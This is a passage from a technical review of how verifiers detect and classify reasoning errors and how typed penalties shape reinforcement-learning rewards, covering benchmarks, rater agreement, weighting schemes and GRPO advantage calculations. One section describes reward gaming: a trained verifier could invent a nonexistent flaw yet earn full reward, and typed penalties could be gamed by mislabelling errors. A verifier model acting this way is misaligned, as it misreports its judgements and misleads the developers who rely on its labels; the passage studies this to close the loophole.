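Among prompted models, GPT-4o scored 61.9 on ProcessBench and o1-mini, an early reasoning model, scored 87.9. GPT-4o's task is easier in the physics system, where it is given a reference solution, but its ProcessBench score suggests that it is far from ideal at locating errors.

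These scores may also slightly overstate verifiers' accuracy. Zheng and colleagues kept a solution in ProcessBench only if three experts out of at most five agreed on the first error, and discarded about 30% of solutions, mostly for lack of agreement. The remaining cases are presumably clearer. The experts also agreed much more often that a solution was correct than on where a wrong one failed. On grade-school problems, the first three experts agreed on 95.9% of the correct solutions and 66.7% of the wrong ones.

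Recent models still miss errors in harder material. In *AdvancedMathBench* (2026), a test on advanced proofs, GPT-5.5 at its highest reasoning setting accepted 112 invalid proofs, and a smaller model, Intern-S2-Preview-35B, accepted 251. Reasoning errors made up 66.1% of the errors GPT-5.5 missed, and strategy errors made up 9.8%. These percentages also depend on how common each kind of error was among the invalid proofs, so they don't show which kind is harder to catch.

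### What PRMBench tests

Song, Su and colleagues (2025) built *PRMBench* to measure detection separately for each kind of fault. They had GPT-4o rewrite correct solutions from PRM800K to include a particular fault, using a different prompt for each category. The benchmark has 6,216 problems with 83,456 step labels. Volunteers checked a tenth of the problems and judged more than 92% of the changes to be correct and reasonable.

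The score is the average of two F1 scores, one for finding faulty steps and one for recognising good ones. The table gives the scores of people, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B (the best of the trained verifiers in the original study) and the 7-billion-parameter PathFinder-PRM.

| Category | What the verifier should notice | People | Qwen 72B | PathFinder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-redundancy | A step that adds nothing | 80.2 | 50.4 | 52.1 |
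| Non-circular logic | Reasoning that returns to an earlier step | 81.7 | 58.8 | 65.8 |
| Empirical soundness | A statement that is false | 84.8 | 73.7 | 73.1 |
| Step consistency | A contradiction between two steps | 85.0 | 71.1 | 68.7 |
| Domain consistency | A rule that is valid elsewhere but not here | 81.3 | 72.2 | 66.3 |
| Confidence invariance | A false statement made with great confidence | 86.1 | 78.6 | 75.0 |
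| Prerequisite sensitivity | A missing condition or assumption | 81.6 | 60.3 | 61.7 |
| Deception resistance | A subtly altered statement that looks right | 82.1 | 71.2 | 69.8 |
| Multi-solution consistency | Nothing, because every step is correct | 96.2 | 99.4 | 99.2 |
| Overall | | 83.8 | 68.2 | 67.7 |

Redundant steps are the hardest category for most trained verifiers. The redundancy problems average 2.0 faulty steps out of 15.3, so a verifier that accepted every step would score about 46, and the Qwen verifier's 50.4 is only a little better. The low score may reflect a different definition of a fault, since a redundant step is not false and a verifier trained to reject wrong steps would not necessarily learn to reject it. Failure to detect missing conditions is more worrying, because leaving out a condition can make a solution wrong.

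Newer results show limited progress. In *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (2026), retraining the 7-billion-parameter Qwen verifier on 12,000 paired examples raised its overall score from 65.5 to 67.0 and its redundancy score from 49.1 to 50.6. *MedPRMBench* (2026) applies the same scoring to medical reasoning, where GPT-5.4 has the highest score, 75.4. Redundancy is again the hardest category for the leading commercial models, at 64.5, followed by subtly altered statements, at 67.0. The medical scores cannot be directly compared with the mathematics scores.

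PRMBench doesn't require the verifier to name an error's category, so its scores measure how well a verifier detects each kind of error, not how well it classifies them. Its categories also don't match the four error types. Both "14 × 1.50 = 20" and the inverted rate would most likely fall under empirical soundness, and no category is specifically for misreading the problem.

The categories help explain the PathFinder-PRM results. The version with one general error label scores higher than the two-type version on all four categories from empirical soundness to confidence invariance, with an average of 71.5 against 70.8. This suggests that separate error types do not help the verifier recognise wrong mathematics. The two-type version makes up the difference mainly on circular reasoning and missing conditions.

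It is also unclear how well planted errors represent real ones. *Premise-Augmented Reasoning Chains* found that altering correct solutions was not a reliable way to measure how well models identify naturally occurring errors.

### How far people agree on types

No benchmark equivalent to ProcessBench exists for the third question, what type of error a step contains. Most of the evidence comes from studies in which two or more raters classified the same errors, often outside mathematics. Most of these studies report Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when raters agree no more often than they would by chance.

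People generally agree less about the type of an error than about whether an answer is correct. In *CulturalRiddles* (2026), annotators judging models' answers to riddles had a kappa of 0.80 on whether an answer was right. On which of 13 error types applied, kappa was 0.41 with credit for near matches and 0.31 without. In *AlphaDiana* (2026), two people marked which error codes applied to runs by AI agents. They agreed on 86.8% of these decisions, but kappa was only 0.472, because most codes apply to few runs and chance alone would have produced about 75% agreement. A language model's average kappa with the two people was slightly higher, at 0.538. The only standard here is the judgement of two people who often disagree, so the higher figure doesn't show that the model classifies errors better than people do.

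Some studies report much higher agreement. Three experts who sorted wrong answers to engineering problems for *EngTrace* (2025) reached 0.912 on a related measure, Fleiss' kappa. Two people reached 0.906 in *Silent Failures in Quantized LLM Reasoning* (2026), a study of models compressed to use less memory. Agreement probably depends on how clearly the categories are defined and how much of the reasoning is visible.

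Models may not apply error categories reliably even when people agree on them. In *Silent Failures*, two language-model judges labelled 600 outputs and agreed on 71.3%. This overall figure hides much lower agreement on some errors. Agreement was 90.3% for outputs with no failure, but 38.8% for a category called premise hijacking, 7.7% for unnecessary calculation after the right answer, and 0% for an early error that silently spreads through the solution.

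Yoshida, Nishida and Nishida (2026), in *Improving Mathematical Reasoning Capabilities in Large Language Models*, classified errors by hand because they doubted model judges. They sorted a Llama model's wrong answers to 583 competition problems into 21 classes. The counts add up to 634 because some problems belonged to several classes. Fifteen of the labels marked cases where the dataset was wrong or the model's answer was actually correct.

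### Which types models confuse

A confusion matrix shows which labels a judge gave to errors of each true type. *Agreement Is Not Validity* (Cohn, Fonteles and colleagues, 2026) includes one for GPT-5.6 Terra, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 5. The errors were made by pupils in online mathematics tutoring, so this is only indirect evidence about language models' solutions, but the categories are close to the ones that matter here. They include "conceptual gap", a wrong mathematical idea, and "procedural slip", a correct strategy carried out wrongly, including arithmetic errors. Raters could also decline to classify an error if the transcript contained too little information.

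Two researchers labelled 100 errors separately, reaching a kappa of 0.588, then settled their 29 disagreements by discussion. The models received the same codebook and 17 worked examples. Their agreement with the settled labels ranged from 0.524 to 0.597, about the same as the researchers' initial agreement.

When the models mislabelled an error from any other category, they most often called it a conceptual gap. The three models each labelled the test's six procedural slips, and of those 18 labels, four were right and 11 were conceptual gap. Six errors are far too few to estimate a rate, but the models showed the same tendency on the 21 errors that the researchers had declined to classify, calling them a conceptual gap 35% of the time. In one case, a pupil had stated two correct division facts before the recording became unclear, and all three models still diagnosed a conceptual gap.

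Using several models does not remove this bias. The three models agreed with one another (kappas of 0.755 to 0.781) much more than with the researchers, and a majority vote among them did no better than the best single model. A newer Gemini model at its maximum reasoning setting scored 0.594, so more reasoning did not help either.

It's uncertain whether models would show the same bias on written solutions, which usually contain more working than a transcript of a child speaking. If they do, a training method that penalises slips more lightly than conceptual errors would often give slips the heavier penalty.

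### How the prompt and the reference answer affect the label

The instructions can also cause low agreement between a model and people. Beesetty (2026), in *Agreeing on the Answer but Not the Reason*, had Claude Sonnet 5 look for cases where a model notices part of a problem and then drops or misapplies it. This failure is closest to a procedural error among the four types. Native speakers of 11 languages checked 179 solutions to translated word problems. Their agreement with Sonnet, measured by kappa, was 0.932 on whether the answer was right but only 0.093 on whether a wrong solution showed this failure.

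Despite that result, the category seems clear enough for people to use. When a second native speaker of each language rated the wrong solutions, the two groups of raters agreed at 0.659, excluding cases the second group found unclear. Beesetty then gave Sonnet the same instructions as the human raters. On the 106 solutions where it gave a definite answer, its agreement with the second group was 0.636, compared with 0.147 for the original prompt.

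The original prompt had a broader definition and no example, and it asked for evidence of every kind of failure in every solution, which may have encouraged Sonnet to find failures. Beesetty changed all three at once, so the experiment doesn't show which change mattered. It also covers only one category, and the people and the model saw the same example, which may have led them to the same narrow reading. Still, it suggests that developers could improve a prompted verifier considerably by testing its instructions on people first.

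The original prompt also allowed several labels for one solution, and 50.1% of the wrong solutions had evidence for more than one. To assign a single label, Beesetty's program checked the categories in a fixed order and stopped at the first match. The share of failures in the category ranged from 26.4% to 76.4%, depending on the order. The physics system also uses a priority order, which could affect its mix of error types in the same way.

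When a reference answer is wrong, a verifier that relies on it can assign a plausible error type to correct reasoning. In the English version of one of Beesetty's problems, a man's dogs have 13 "puppies with spots" each, and the correct answer is that 89% of all the puppies have spots. The Bengali and Chinese translations leave out the spots, so the right answer to the translated problem is 11%, which many models gave. People checked 32 solutions to the mistranslated problems. Sonnet reported the failure in 27 of them, while the two groups of people reported it in 4 and 8.

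A verifier needs less of this judgement for errors that a program can test for. The sign rule in *LinAlg-Bench* only compares two numbers, and the code test of Shrestha and colleagues was also reliable. Both depend on knowing the right answer, but they suggest that a verifier can identify computational errors much more reliably than it can tell the other three types apart.

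## How each kind of error is given a penalty

After a verifier has labelled the errors in a solution, the training method has to turn those labels into a reward. The simplest way is to start at 1 and subtract a penalty weight for each error:

R = 1 − (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ)

Here n is the number of errors, and each w depends on the type of error. Suppose, for illustration, that the penalty is 0.5 for a comprehension error, 0.4 for a conceptual error, 0.3 for a procedural error and 0.1 for a computational error. The four wrong solutions to Ana's problem then score 0.5, 0.6, 0.7 and 0.9. The $16 solution, which contains a bad multiplication and a misread discount, scores 0.4.

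The formula leaves open where the weights come from. It also leaves open which errors count when one mistake makes several steps wrong.

### Weights from surveys

Singha Roy, Baral and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs understand Math?*, took their weights from a survey. Their MAPLE score measures how wrong a solution is, so a higher score is worse. They had language models compare their own wrong answers with the correct solutions and describe their mistakes, then grouped similar descriptions under seven labels: complete misunderstanding, partial misunderstanding, incorrect method, right method applied incorrectly, calculation error, incoherent output and no solution. Survey respondents ranked the labels by how wrong each kind of error makes an answer, and the team turned the rankings into weights between 0.10 and 1.00.

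A judge model labels the errors in each step, and the first formula combines them into an error rate e:

e = Σ w × log(1 + f) / Σ w

Here f is the number of times a label occurs in the solution, and both sums run over all the labels. Because of the division, only the ratios between the weights matter. The logarithm makes repeated errors count for less, so a second error of the same type adds a little under 60% as much as the first.

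Together, the logarithm and the spread of weights leave the lightest type with almost no influence. In the simple sum at the start of this section, ten errors with a weight of 0.10 add the same penalty as one error with a weight of 1.00. In MAPLE, it would take 1,023 of the lighter errors to match one of the heavier, because log(1,024) is ten times log(2). A ranking of the types isn't enough to determine which ratio is better, because it gives their order but not the distances between them.

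The second formula brings in the solution's validity v and redundancy r, which both run from 0 to 1:

MAPLE = tanh(e × v / r)

The function tanh keeps the result below 1. In the printed formula, the score increases with validity and decreases with redundancy, which is the opposite of what Singha Roy and colleagues describe and of what one would expect of a measure of wrongness. For example, the $16 solution has one computational and one comprehension error. With the illustrative weights from above and natural logarithms, e is 0.6 × 0.693 / 1.3, or about 0.32. If validity is 0.5 and redundancy is 0.2, the score is 0.66. Raising validity to 0.9 worsens the score to 0.89, while doubling redundancy to 0.4 instead improves it to 0.38.

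The printed formula most likely has v and r swapped. Switching them back would make it match the description, but a solution with no redundancy would then score zero no matter how many errors it contained. It is unclear which version produced the published scores, which rise with problem difficulty and are highest for Llama-3-8B.

Ratings give more information than rankings. *Elementary Math Word Problem Generation using Large Language Models* (2025) lists twelve kinds of fault in word problems written by a model. Two mathematics teachers rated the severity of each from 1 to 5, and the ratings became the weights. On this scale, no fault can have more than five times the weight of another, so the design of the questionnaire partly determines the weights. With only two raters, each teacher's opinion also has a large effect.

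### Why type and severity differ

A survey gives every error of the same type the same weight, but these errors can differ greatly in severity, which is the damage an error does to a solution.

Suppose a solver working on Ana's problem makes a computational error, misplacing the decimal point and getting $2.10 for 14 × 1.50. The bill then appears to be below $15, so the solver never works out the discount, which is the hardest part of the problem. In a proof, a wrong sign can do even more harm by making a false inequality look true. But a misconception can be harmless. If Ana had bought nine pens for $13.50, a solver who believed that the discount applies to the whole bill once it passes $15 would still get the right answer.

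Instructions for human graders often penalise errors by severity. The New York State Education Department's scoring guide for its grade 5 mathematics test (NYSED, 2024) lets a top-scoring answer contain "inconsequential errors". An answer can earn two credits if it has a wrong solution but sound procedures, or if it shows a minor misunderstanding, so a slip and a misconception can receive the same penalty. The proof-checking guidelines in *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (2026) use both type and severity. They list errors by type, but count a wrong calculation only if it affects the reasoning that follows.

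If a penalty is meant to reflect the damage an error does, severity is a more direct measure than error type, which is only a rough substitute. The better argument for weighting penalties by type is that some errors are easier to fix by other means. This is the usual reason for penalising calculation errors less.

### Severity grades as rewards in translation

Machine translation used severity grades before mathematical reasoning did. Evaluators mark the faulty words in a translation and grade each error as minor, major or critical. Ramos, Almeida and colleagues (2024) turned these grades into rewards in *Fine-Grained Reward Optimization for Machine Translation using Error Severity Mappings*. They used xCOMET, an automatic evaluator, to find and grade the errors, and gave every token (a word or piece of a word) a reward based on its grade.

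The team tried five sets of rewards on English-to-French translation. The last column gives the resulting score on COMET22, an automatic measure of translation quality. The model scored 86.01 before this training.

| Rewards | Correct | Minor | Major | Critical | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right or wrong only | 1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | 85.87 |
| Standard evaluation weights | 0 | −1 | −5 | −25 | 85.97 |
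| Standard weights, made positive | 25 | 5 | 1 | 0 | 82.20 |
| The team's own weights | 8 | 4 | 2 | 1 | 87.17 |
| The team's own weights, made negative | −1 | −2 | −4 | −8 | 85.90 |

Only the team's own weights improved on the starting score. Ramos and colleagues credit the gradual steps between the grades, but this can't be the whole explanation, because the weights in the bottom row also double at each step and scored slightly worse than no reinforcement learning. With one score per row and one language pair, the table doesn't show why the fourth row's weights raised the score.

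It does give a reason to be careful with weights like MAPLE's. The standard weights are an established way to evaluate translations, but they brought no improvement when used as rewards, so weights that match people's judgement of errors may not be the best ones for training a model.

The human evaluations were mixed. Two professional translators scored 200 English-to-German translations from 0 to 100. The model with severity rewards got 66.9 from one translator and 56.1 from the other, compared with 66.8 and 57.6 for a model that received a single score for each sentence. In a second evaluation, which included much longer texts, severity rewards led by 2.3 points on average, and by more on the longer texts. Neither comparison isolates the effect of severity, because the severity rewards also show the model where the errors are.

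Ramos and colleagues left it to future work to learn the weights during training. Later systems for other tasks, including one for mathematical proofs, have also used severity grades.

### A three-level scale for proofs

In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) give each proof a single grade. A complete and rigorous proof gets 1, a sound proof with minor errors or omitted details gets 0.5, and a proof with a fatal error or a critical gap gets 0. The penalty for an error depends on whether it breaks the argument, regardless of its type.

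The team trained a verifier to assign these grades. Mathematical experts graded a sample of proofs, and the verifier earned a reward of 1 − |s′ − s|, where s′ is its own grade and s is the expert's. Because the reward depends only on the grades, the verifier can report a nonexistent flaw in a proof that deserves 0.5, grade it 0.5 and still earn the full reward.

The solution was to add a second verifier that checks whether the problems reported by the first one exist and whether they justify its grade. The first verifier's reward is multiplied by the second verifier's score. The average quality score of the reported problems rose from 0.85 to 0.96, but the second verifier also produced these scores, so they aren't independent evidence. The grades stayed as accurate as before, which shows why checking grades alone was not enough.

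Typed penalties could have the same loophole. Under the illustrative weights, a comprehension error carries a penalty of 0.5, the same as a conceptual error and a computational error combined. A verifier trained only to get the total right could label a misreading as those two errors instead. The reward would be correct, but any correction based on the labels would be useless.

Shao and colleagues also reward the proof-writing model for grading itself honestly. The model's reward is 0.76 times the grade of the proof plus 0.24 times a score for its self-assessment. A model that writes a fatally flawed proof can earn 0.24 by describing the flaw accurately, but gets nothing if it calls the proof perfect. For a proof that deserves a grade of 0.5, the reward is 0.62 if the self-assessment is accurate and at most 0.50 if the model claims the proof is perfect.

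With extensive searching and checking, the trained model solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate competition. These results show that severity grades can be used to train a very strong model. The team didn't compare three levels with pass or fail, so the results don't show whether three levels work better.

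### Weights that adapt during training

A fixed weight can become a poor fit as the model improves. Once the model rarely makes one kind of error, a large penalty for that error has little effect, and the errors it still makes often may deserve more weight. *MetaRubric* (Fan and Yoon, 2026) adjusts the weights to the model's current errors.

They work mainly on medical questions, where a judge model checks each answer against a list of criteria. Every criterion belongs to one of four classes, which are nice-to-have, should-have, must-have and contraindication (something the answer must avoid). Each class has a base weight ω, and the weight in use is:

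w = ω × exp(τ)

The adjustment τ starts at zero and changes after each stage of training:

new τ = old τ + η × (L − average L)

L is the share of criteria in a group that the model fails, and η sets the size of the change. Suppose a should-have group has a weight of 2 and a failure rate of 60%, a must-have group has a weight of 4 and a failure rate of 20%, and η is 0.5. The average failure rate is 40%, so τ is 0.1 for the first group and −0.1 for the second. The first group's weight rises to about 2.21, and the second's falls to about 3.62.

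Fan and Yoon limit these changes so that a common minor failure can't outweigh a rare serious one. If each class has twice the base weight of the class below it, no weight can more than double or halve. The should-have class could still double to 4 while the must-have class halved to 2, so a separate rule keeps the classes in order. In one example, the model was overstating a study's findings. The penalty for overstatement rose from 6 points to 8, and the credit for using the study's evidence fell from 6 to 5.

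If this method were applied to mathematics, the penalty for calculation errors might not stay small. It would rise if the model often miscalculated, although the order of the classes would stop it from exceeding the penalty for a more serious class of error.

It is hard to tell how much the adaptive weights help, partly because each result comes from a single training run. With a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model, the full method scored 13.02 on HealthBench-Hard, a set of difficult medical conversations, and 26.35 on MMOral-OPG, a test on dental X-rays. Keeping both the weights and the wording of the criteria fixed reduced these scores by 3.17 and 4.40 points. Changing the weights mattered more than changing the wording on the X-ray test, but less on the medical conversations.

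Fan and Yoon also trained a new model with the final weights and wording from the start. It scored 9.04 and 21.78, lower than the 10.56 and 23.18 from ordinary training with a fixed list of criteria. If the difference is real, weights that suit a model late in training work poorly at the start, so copying the final values of adaptive weights won't produce good fixed ones.

A penalty's weight has no effect if the verifier misses the error, and omissions seem especially easy to miss. Fan and Yoon took 1,000 answers that had earned credit and had GPT-5.5 delete everything that a particular criterion required. GPT-4o-mini still credited 82.0% of the criteria it had credited before, and GPT-5.4-mini still credited 69.8%. The test used medical answers, but it suggests that a skipped step in a solution may often go unpenalised.

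### When one mistake makes several steps wrong

The computational solution to Ana's problem contains one mistake, 14 × 1.50 = 20, but three of its four steps have a number that differs from the correct solution. A verifier that compares each step with the correct solution could penalise this mistake three times, so the penalty would depend on how many steps follow the mistake.

The table applies the illustrative weights under three counting rules. Under the first, a step that is wrong only because of earlier errors has the same type as the most recent of those errors. Rewards can't fall below zero.

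| Solution | Every step that differs from the reference | First error only | Each new error |
|---|---|---|---|
| $19.00, slip in step 2 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| $16.80, misreading in step 3 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| $16.00, both mistakes | 0 | 0.9 | 0.4 |

Counting only the first error avoids double penalties, but when the weights are unequal, it can give a higher reward to a solution with more errors. The $16.00 solution contains the same misreading as the $16.80 one and an extra slip, yet it gets a much higher reward because the slip comes first and has a smaller penalty, and the misreading isn't counted. With equal weights, the two solutions would get the same reward.

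Counting each new error gives the most sensible results, but the verifier has to judge each step given the steps before it. Zhang and Graf do this with their "conditionally correct" label. *Premise-Augmented Reasoning Chains Improve Error Identification in Math reasoning with LLMs* has a separate error class for steps that build on wrong earlier results, and a training method could give that class zero weight.

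*ParseBench-2* (2026), a test of how accurately models convert documents into structured text, records the type and severity of each error separately. It groups some errors that share a cause, such as those that come from writing a whole table with a different decimal convention. The first error at each severity level gets the full penalty, since one wrong number can mislead a reader however long the page is. Later errors count for less on long pages.

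Grouping errors by cause is harder in mathematics. Cole, the pupil who always subtracted the smaller digit from the larger, made 11 errors with a single cause. One penalty would treat his consistent false rule like an isolated slip, but 11 would penalise him repeatedly for one belief. Penalising each error makes sense for measuring how unreliable the answers are, while a single penalty makes sense for counting what the pupil has to unlearn.

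Some scoring schemes penalise early mistakes more heavily. In *Unmasking Reasoning Processes* (2026), human graders award up to 7 points for covering the steps of a standard solution. They also subtract up to 1 point for the first critical error, and subtract less the later it comes. In a four-step solution, they subtract 1 point for an error in step 1 and 0.25 for one in step 4. The wrong step has already lost its share of the 7 points, so the scheme penalises it twice. Position is also a crude measure of severity. In Ana's problem, a multiplication slip in step 2 would lose more under this deduction than a misread discount in step 3, if the graders considered both critical.

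### Credit for correct work after an error

Examiners handle this situation with a rule called follow-through, or error carried forward. A pupil loses marks for a mistake once, and can still earn marks for later work that correctly uses the wrong result. The $19.00 solution would lose a mark for the multiplication and keep the marks for working out the discount on a $20 bill. The $2.10 solution is harder to mark. Its later steps are correct for the wrong bill, but they don't require working out a discount, so there is no discount work to credit. Follow-through is reasonable only when the later work still demonstrates the skill the question tests.

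Language models seem to apply this rule too generously. *RealMath-Eval* (Mao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compared the marks that four language models and expert graders gave to 224 high-school exam answers, covering 14 problems. The models had the reference solution and a marking scheme for each step. No model gave exactly the right mark on more than 37.9% of the answers, and the models were wrong by two or more points on between 26.3% and 48.7%. When a second person marked 50 of the answers, the two people agreed exactly on 82.0% and never differed by two points.

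The team then looked for the cause of each large disagreement between Gemini 3 Pro and the graders. Of the 64 cases, 26 were about the severity of an error, often because Gemini gave follow-through credit that the graders had refused. Another 20 were about gaps in the logic, which Gemini tended to mark leniently, and 18 were about skipped steps or unusual presentation.

In one case, a student had to simplify a trigonometric function, find some of its properties and prove an inequality about it. The student replaced 2 sin x cos x with 2 sin 2x instead of sin 2x. The graders gave 2 points out of 14 because the rest of the work was about the wrong function. Gemini gave 11. It labelled the mistake a "Major Error", but awarded full credit for some later parts and partial credit for others. It also noted that the wrong function happened to have the same minimum as the right one on the given interval.

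This case also shows that the type of an error can be a poor guide to how serious it is. The extra factor of 2 could be a slip, for which the illustrative weights would deduct 10%, or a misremembered formula, for which they would deduct 40%. The graders deducted 12 of the 14 points, or about 86%.

Mao and colleagues argue that the main problem in such cases is how models score an error, more than whether they detect it. Changing the instructions didn't solve it. When one prompt told Gemini to continue unclear reasoning in the student's own direction before scoring, the share of marks off by two or more points rose from 28.7% to 33.9%. Showing the models two marked answers to the same problem didn't help much, and Gemini and Qwen 3.5 Plus still gave the exact mark less than 40% of the time.

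The models graded solutions written by other language models more accurately, and these are closer to the solutions a verifier is trained on. Gemini was wrong by two or more points on 12.8% of 224 such solutions and GPT-5.2 on 26.9%, compared with 28.7% and 41.1% of the students' answers. Mao and colleagues didn't sort these disagreements by cause, so we don't know whether follow-through credit is as large a problem when the solver is a model.

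## What unequal penalties do to a model in training

The most common way of training reasoning models does not use a solution's reward directly. In Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), the policy, meaning the model in training, writes several solutions to the same problem, and the algorithm compares their rewards. Each solution gets an advantage:

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

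Training makes every token in a solution more likely if the advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. In an example from *What Broke & Why* (2026), four attempts at a question score 1, 0, 0 and 1. The mean and the standard deviation are both 0.5, so the right attempts get an advantage of +1 and the wrong ones get −1.

When each type of error has its own penalty, a wrong solution can score above the group mean, which is impossible when rewards are only 1 or 0.

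### Two worked groups

Suppose a correct solution earns a reward of 1, and a wrong one earns −1.0 for a conceptual error, −0.8 for a comprehension error, −0.6 for a procedural error and −0.2 for a computational error. If the policy writes the four wrong solutions to Ana's problem, one with each type of error, the mean reward is −0.65 and the standard deviation is about 0.296.

| Solution | Reward | Advantage | Advantage with equal penalties |
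|---|---|---|---|
| Conceptual, $9.33 | −1.0 | −1.18 | 0 |
| Comprehension, $16.80 | −0.8 | −0.51 | 0 |
| Procedural, $4.80 | −0.6 | +0.17 | 0 |
| Computational, $19.00 | −0.2 | +1.52 | 0 |

The model would learn nothing from this group if the penalties were equal. Because they are unequal, training makes the $19.00 solution much more likely, including its incorrect line "14 × 1.50 = 20".

Now replace the comprehension error with a correct solution. The mean is −0.2 and the standard deviation is about 0.748.

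| Solution | Reward | Advantage | Advantage with equal penalties of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, $19.80 | 1 | +1.60 | +1.73 |
| Conceptual, $9.33 | −1.0 | −1.07 | −0.58 |
| Procedural, $4.80 | −0.6 | −0.53 | −0.58 |
| Computational, $19.00 | −0.2 | 0 | −0.58 |

The computational error earns exactly the group mean, so training neither encourages nor discourages it.

Multiplying every reward by the same positive number does not change these advantages, because the mean and standard deviation scale by the same factor. Adding a constant to every reward does not change them either. The earlier weights, which ranged from 0.1 to 0.5 and were subtracted from a starting score of 1, therefore give the all-wrong group the same four advantages, but with those for the conceptual and comprehension errors swapped.

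The size of the penalties relative to the reward for a correct solution does matter. If the three penalties in the second group double while the correct solution still earns 1, the computational error's advantage rises from 0 to +0.23. The harsher penalties lower the mean reward, which leaves the mildest error above it. The earlier weights have the same problem because they put a computational error only 0.1 below a correct solution. They would give the computational error in the second group an advantage of +0.63.

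*Teaching Language Models to Reason with Tools* (2025) includes a rare test of penalty size, though only for faulty code. Accuracy on the 2024 AIME competition peaked at 43.1% with a penalty of 0.1, compared with 37.9% without one. With a penalty of 0.5, it jumped to 41.4% and then fell sharply. The two runs started from different models, so the penalty may not explain the whole difference.

Dividing by the standard deviation can also turn a tiny difference in penalties into a large advantage. Suppose a group has three solutions with conceptual errors, each penalised 1.0, and one with a computational error. The computational one gets an advantage of +1.73 whether its penalty is 0.2 or 0.99. A correct solution grouped with three equally penalised wrong ones also gets +1.73.

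This affects any reward that scores some failures higher than others. *Arctic-Text2SQL-R1* (2025) trains a model to write database queries, with a reward of 1 for the right result, 0.1 for a query that runs but returns the wrong result, and 0 otherwise. Under the standard formula, a query that earns only 0.1 in a group with three that don't run would get the full +1.73, the same as a correct query would in its place.

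### How often every solution is wrong

All-wrong groups are common when problems are hard for the model. In *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?* (Xin, 2026), a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model wrote eight solutions to each of 24,998 mathematics problems. Under the most flexible of four answer checkers, all eight solutions got the same mark in 64.8% of the groups. Only 26.3% of all solutions passed, so all eight can have passed in at most 26.3% of the groups and must have failed in at least 38.5%. If typed penalties were added in training, they alone would determine which solutions to reinforce in those all-wrong groups.

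Researchers disagree about whether a training signal from such groups is useful. *CAPO* (2025) argues that it is by comparing two wrong solutions. One has the right idea but ends with an off-by-one error, while the other uses an irrelevant method throughout. A right-or-wrong reward gives the first no credit for its sound reasoning.

In *CoRPO*, Garg, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue that a failed solution should never get a positive advantage, however bad the rest of the group is. *EFRame* (2025) raises a similar concern about secondary rewards. If every answer in a group is wrong, a reward for brevity, for example, can reinforce the shortest one. The paper's experiments therefore use right-or-wrong rewards wherever possible.

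Both sides are partly right, because a solution with a slip contains good steps and a bad one, and standard GRPO gives them all the same advantage. *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning* (2026) examined 1,000 solutions by an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model and found that 49.9% of the steps in solutions with a wrong answer were correct, while 18.2% of the steps in solutions with a right answer were wrong.

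Garg and colleagues propose a small change to the calculation. They choose a minimum reward for an acceptable solution and never let the baseline fall below it:

baseline = the larger of the group mean and the minimum

With a minimum of 0, and without dividing by the standard deviation, the four wrong solutions in the first group get −1.0, −0.8, −0.6 and −0.2. Training then discourages all four while keeping the order of the error types, with the conceptual error discouraged most. The team tested the change on models that rate other models' solutions. Models trained this way on code did better on mathematics than models trained with ordinary GRPO, and those trained on mathematics did better on code. The change is still untested on models that write solutions under typed penalties.

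*Good Learners Think Their Thinking* (2025) switches off its step-level rewards when every solution in a group is wrong. This avoids reinforcing errors, but it also loses the training signal from the hardest problems.

### Penalising from the first error only

Another option is to give the good and bad parts of a wrong solution different advantages. *Save the Good Prefix* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) uses a verifier only to find the first error. Every step of a correct solution gets a reward of 1. In a wrong solution, the steps before the first error get 0.5, and everything from the error onwards gets 0. The method then subtracts the group mean but does not divide by the standard deviation, because the division can be unstable when rewards are not just 1 or 0.

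Suppose each of the four wrong solutions to Ana's problem has four steps of equal length. Their first errors are in steps 1, 3, 4 and 2, so their average rewards are 0, 0.25, 0.375 and 0.125, and the group mean is about 0.19. Every step before a first error gets an advantage of about +0.31, and every step from the error onwards gets about −0.19, regardless of the type of error. Training therefore makes the line "14 × 1.50 = 20" less likely and the correct price of a pen, in step 1 of the same solution, more likely.

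The team first checked that these early steps were worth keeping. Of 3,000 wrong solutions, 88% had at least one correct step before the first error, and those steps made up 34% of the solution on average. The team also had a model attempt each of the 30 problems from the 2025 AIME 32 times, then continue from the good part of its failed attempts. The model then solved eight problems that it had failed on all 32 initial attempts. The continuations gave it many extra tries, so the good steps may not explain all of the improvement.

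The table shows average accuracy on eight mathematics benchmarks. The third column reports a method that adds average step scores to the outcome reward. The fourth reports a method that gives a wrong solution more credit the later its first error comes, but applies the resulting reward to the whole solution.

| Model | Outcome only | Step scores added | Credit to whole solution | Penalty from first error |
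|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 33.7 | 31.8 | 32.4 | 35.4 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 36.6 | 35.2 | 35.0 | 38.0 |
| Qwen3-4B | 42.9 | 39.8 | 43.1 | 44.8 |

The method in the fourth column is the closest to typed penalties as described so far, because it grades wrong solutions and gives each one a single advantage. It did worse than outcome rewards alone on two of the three models. Penalising from the first error did better on all three, by 1.4 to 1.9 points. This suggests that where a penalty falls in the solution may matter more than how finely it is graded, although all three models belong to the same family.

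A training method could combine the two ideas by penalising only the wrong step and setting the size of that penalty by error type. A calculation slip would then get a small negative advantage instead of a positive one.

### Mislabelled errors

Suppose conceptual errors carry a penalty of 1.0 and computational errors 0.2, and the verifier swaps the two labels 30% of the time. The expected penalties are:

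conceptual: 0.7 × 1.0 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.76

computational: 0.7 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 1.0 = 0.44

The intended penalty gap of 0.8 falls to 0.32 because the verifier mislabels some errors. More generally, the gap shrinks by a factor of 1 − a − b, where a is the share of high-penalty errors that the verifier labels as low-penalty and b is the share of low-penalty errors that it labels as high-penalty. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of verifier errors, gives the same factor for verifiers that confuse right and wrong answers. If a + b equals 1, the labels carry no information about the type of error. If it exceeds 1, the scheme on average penalises the low-penalty type more than the high-penalty type.

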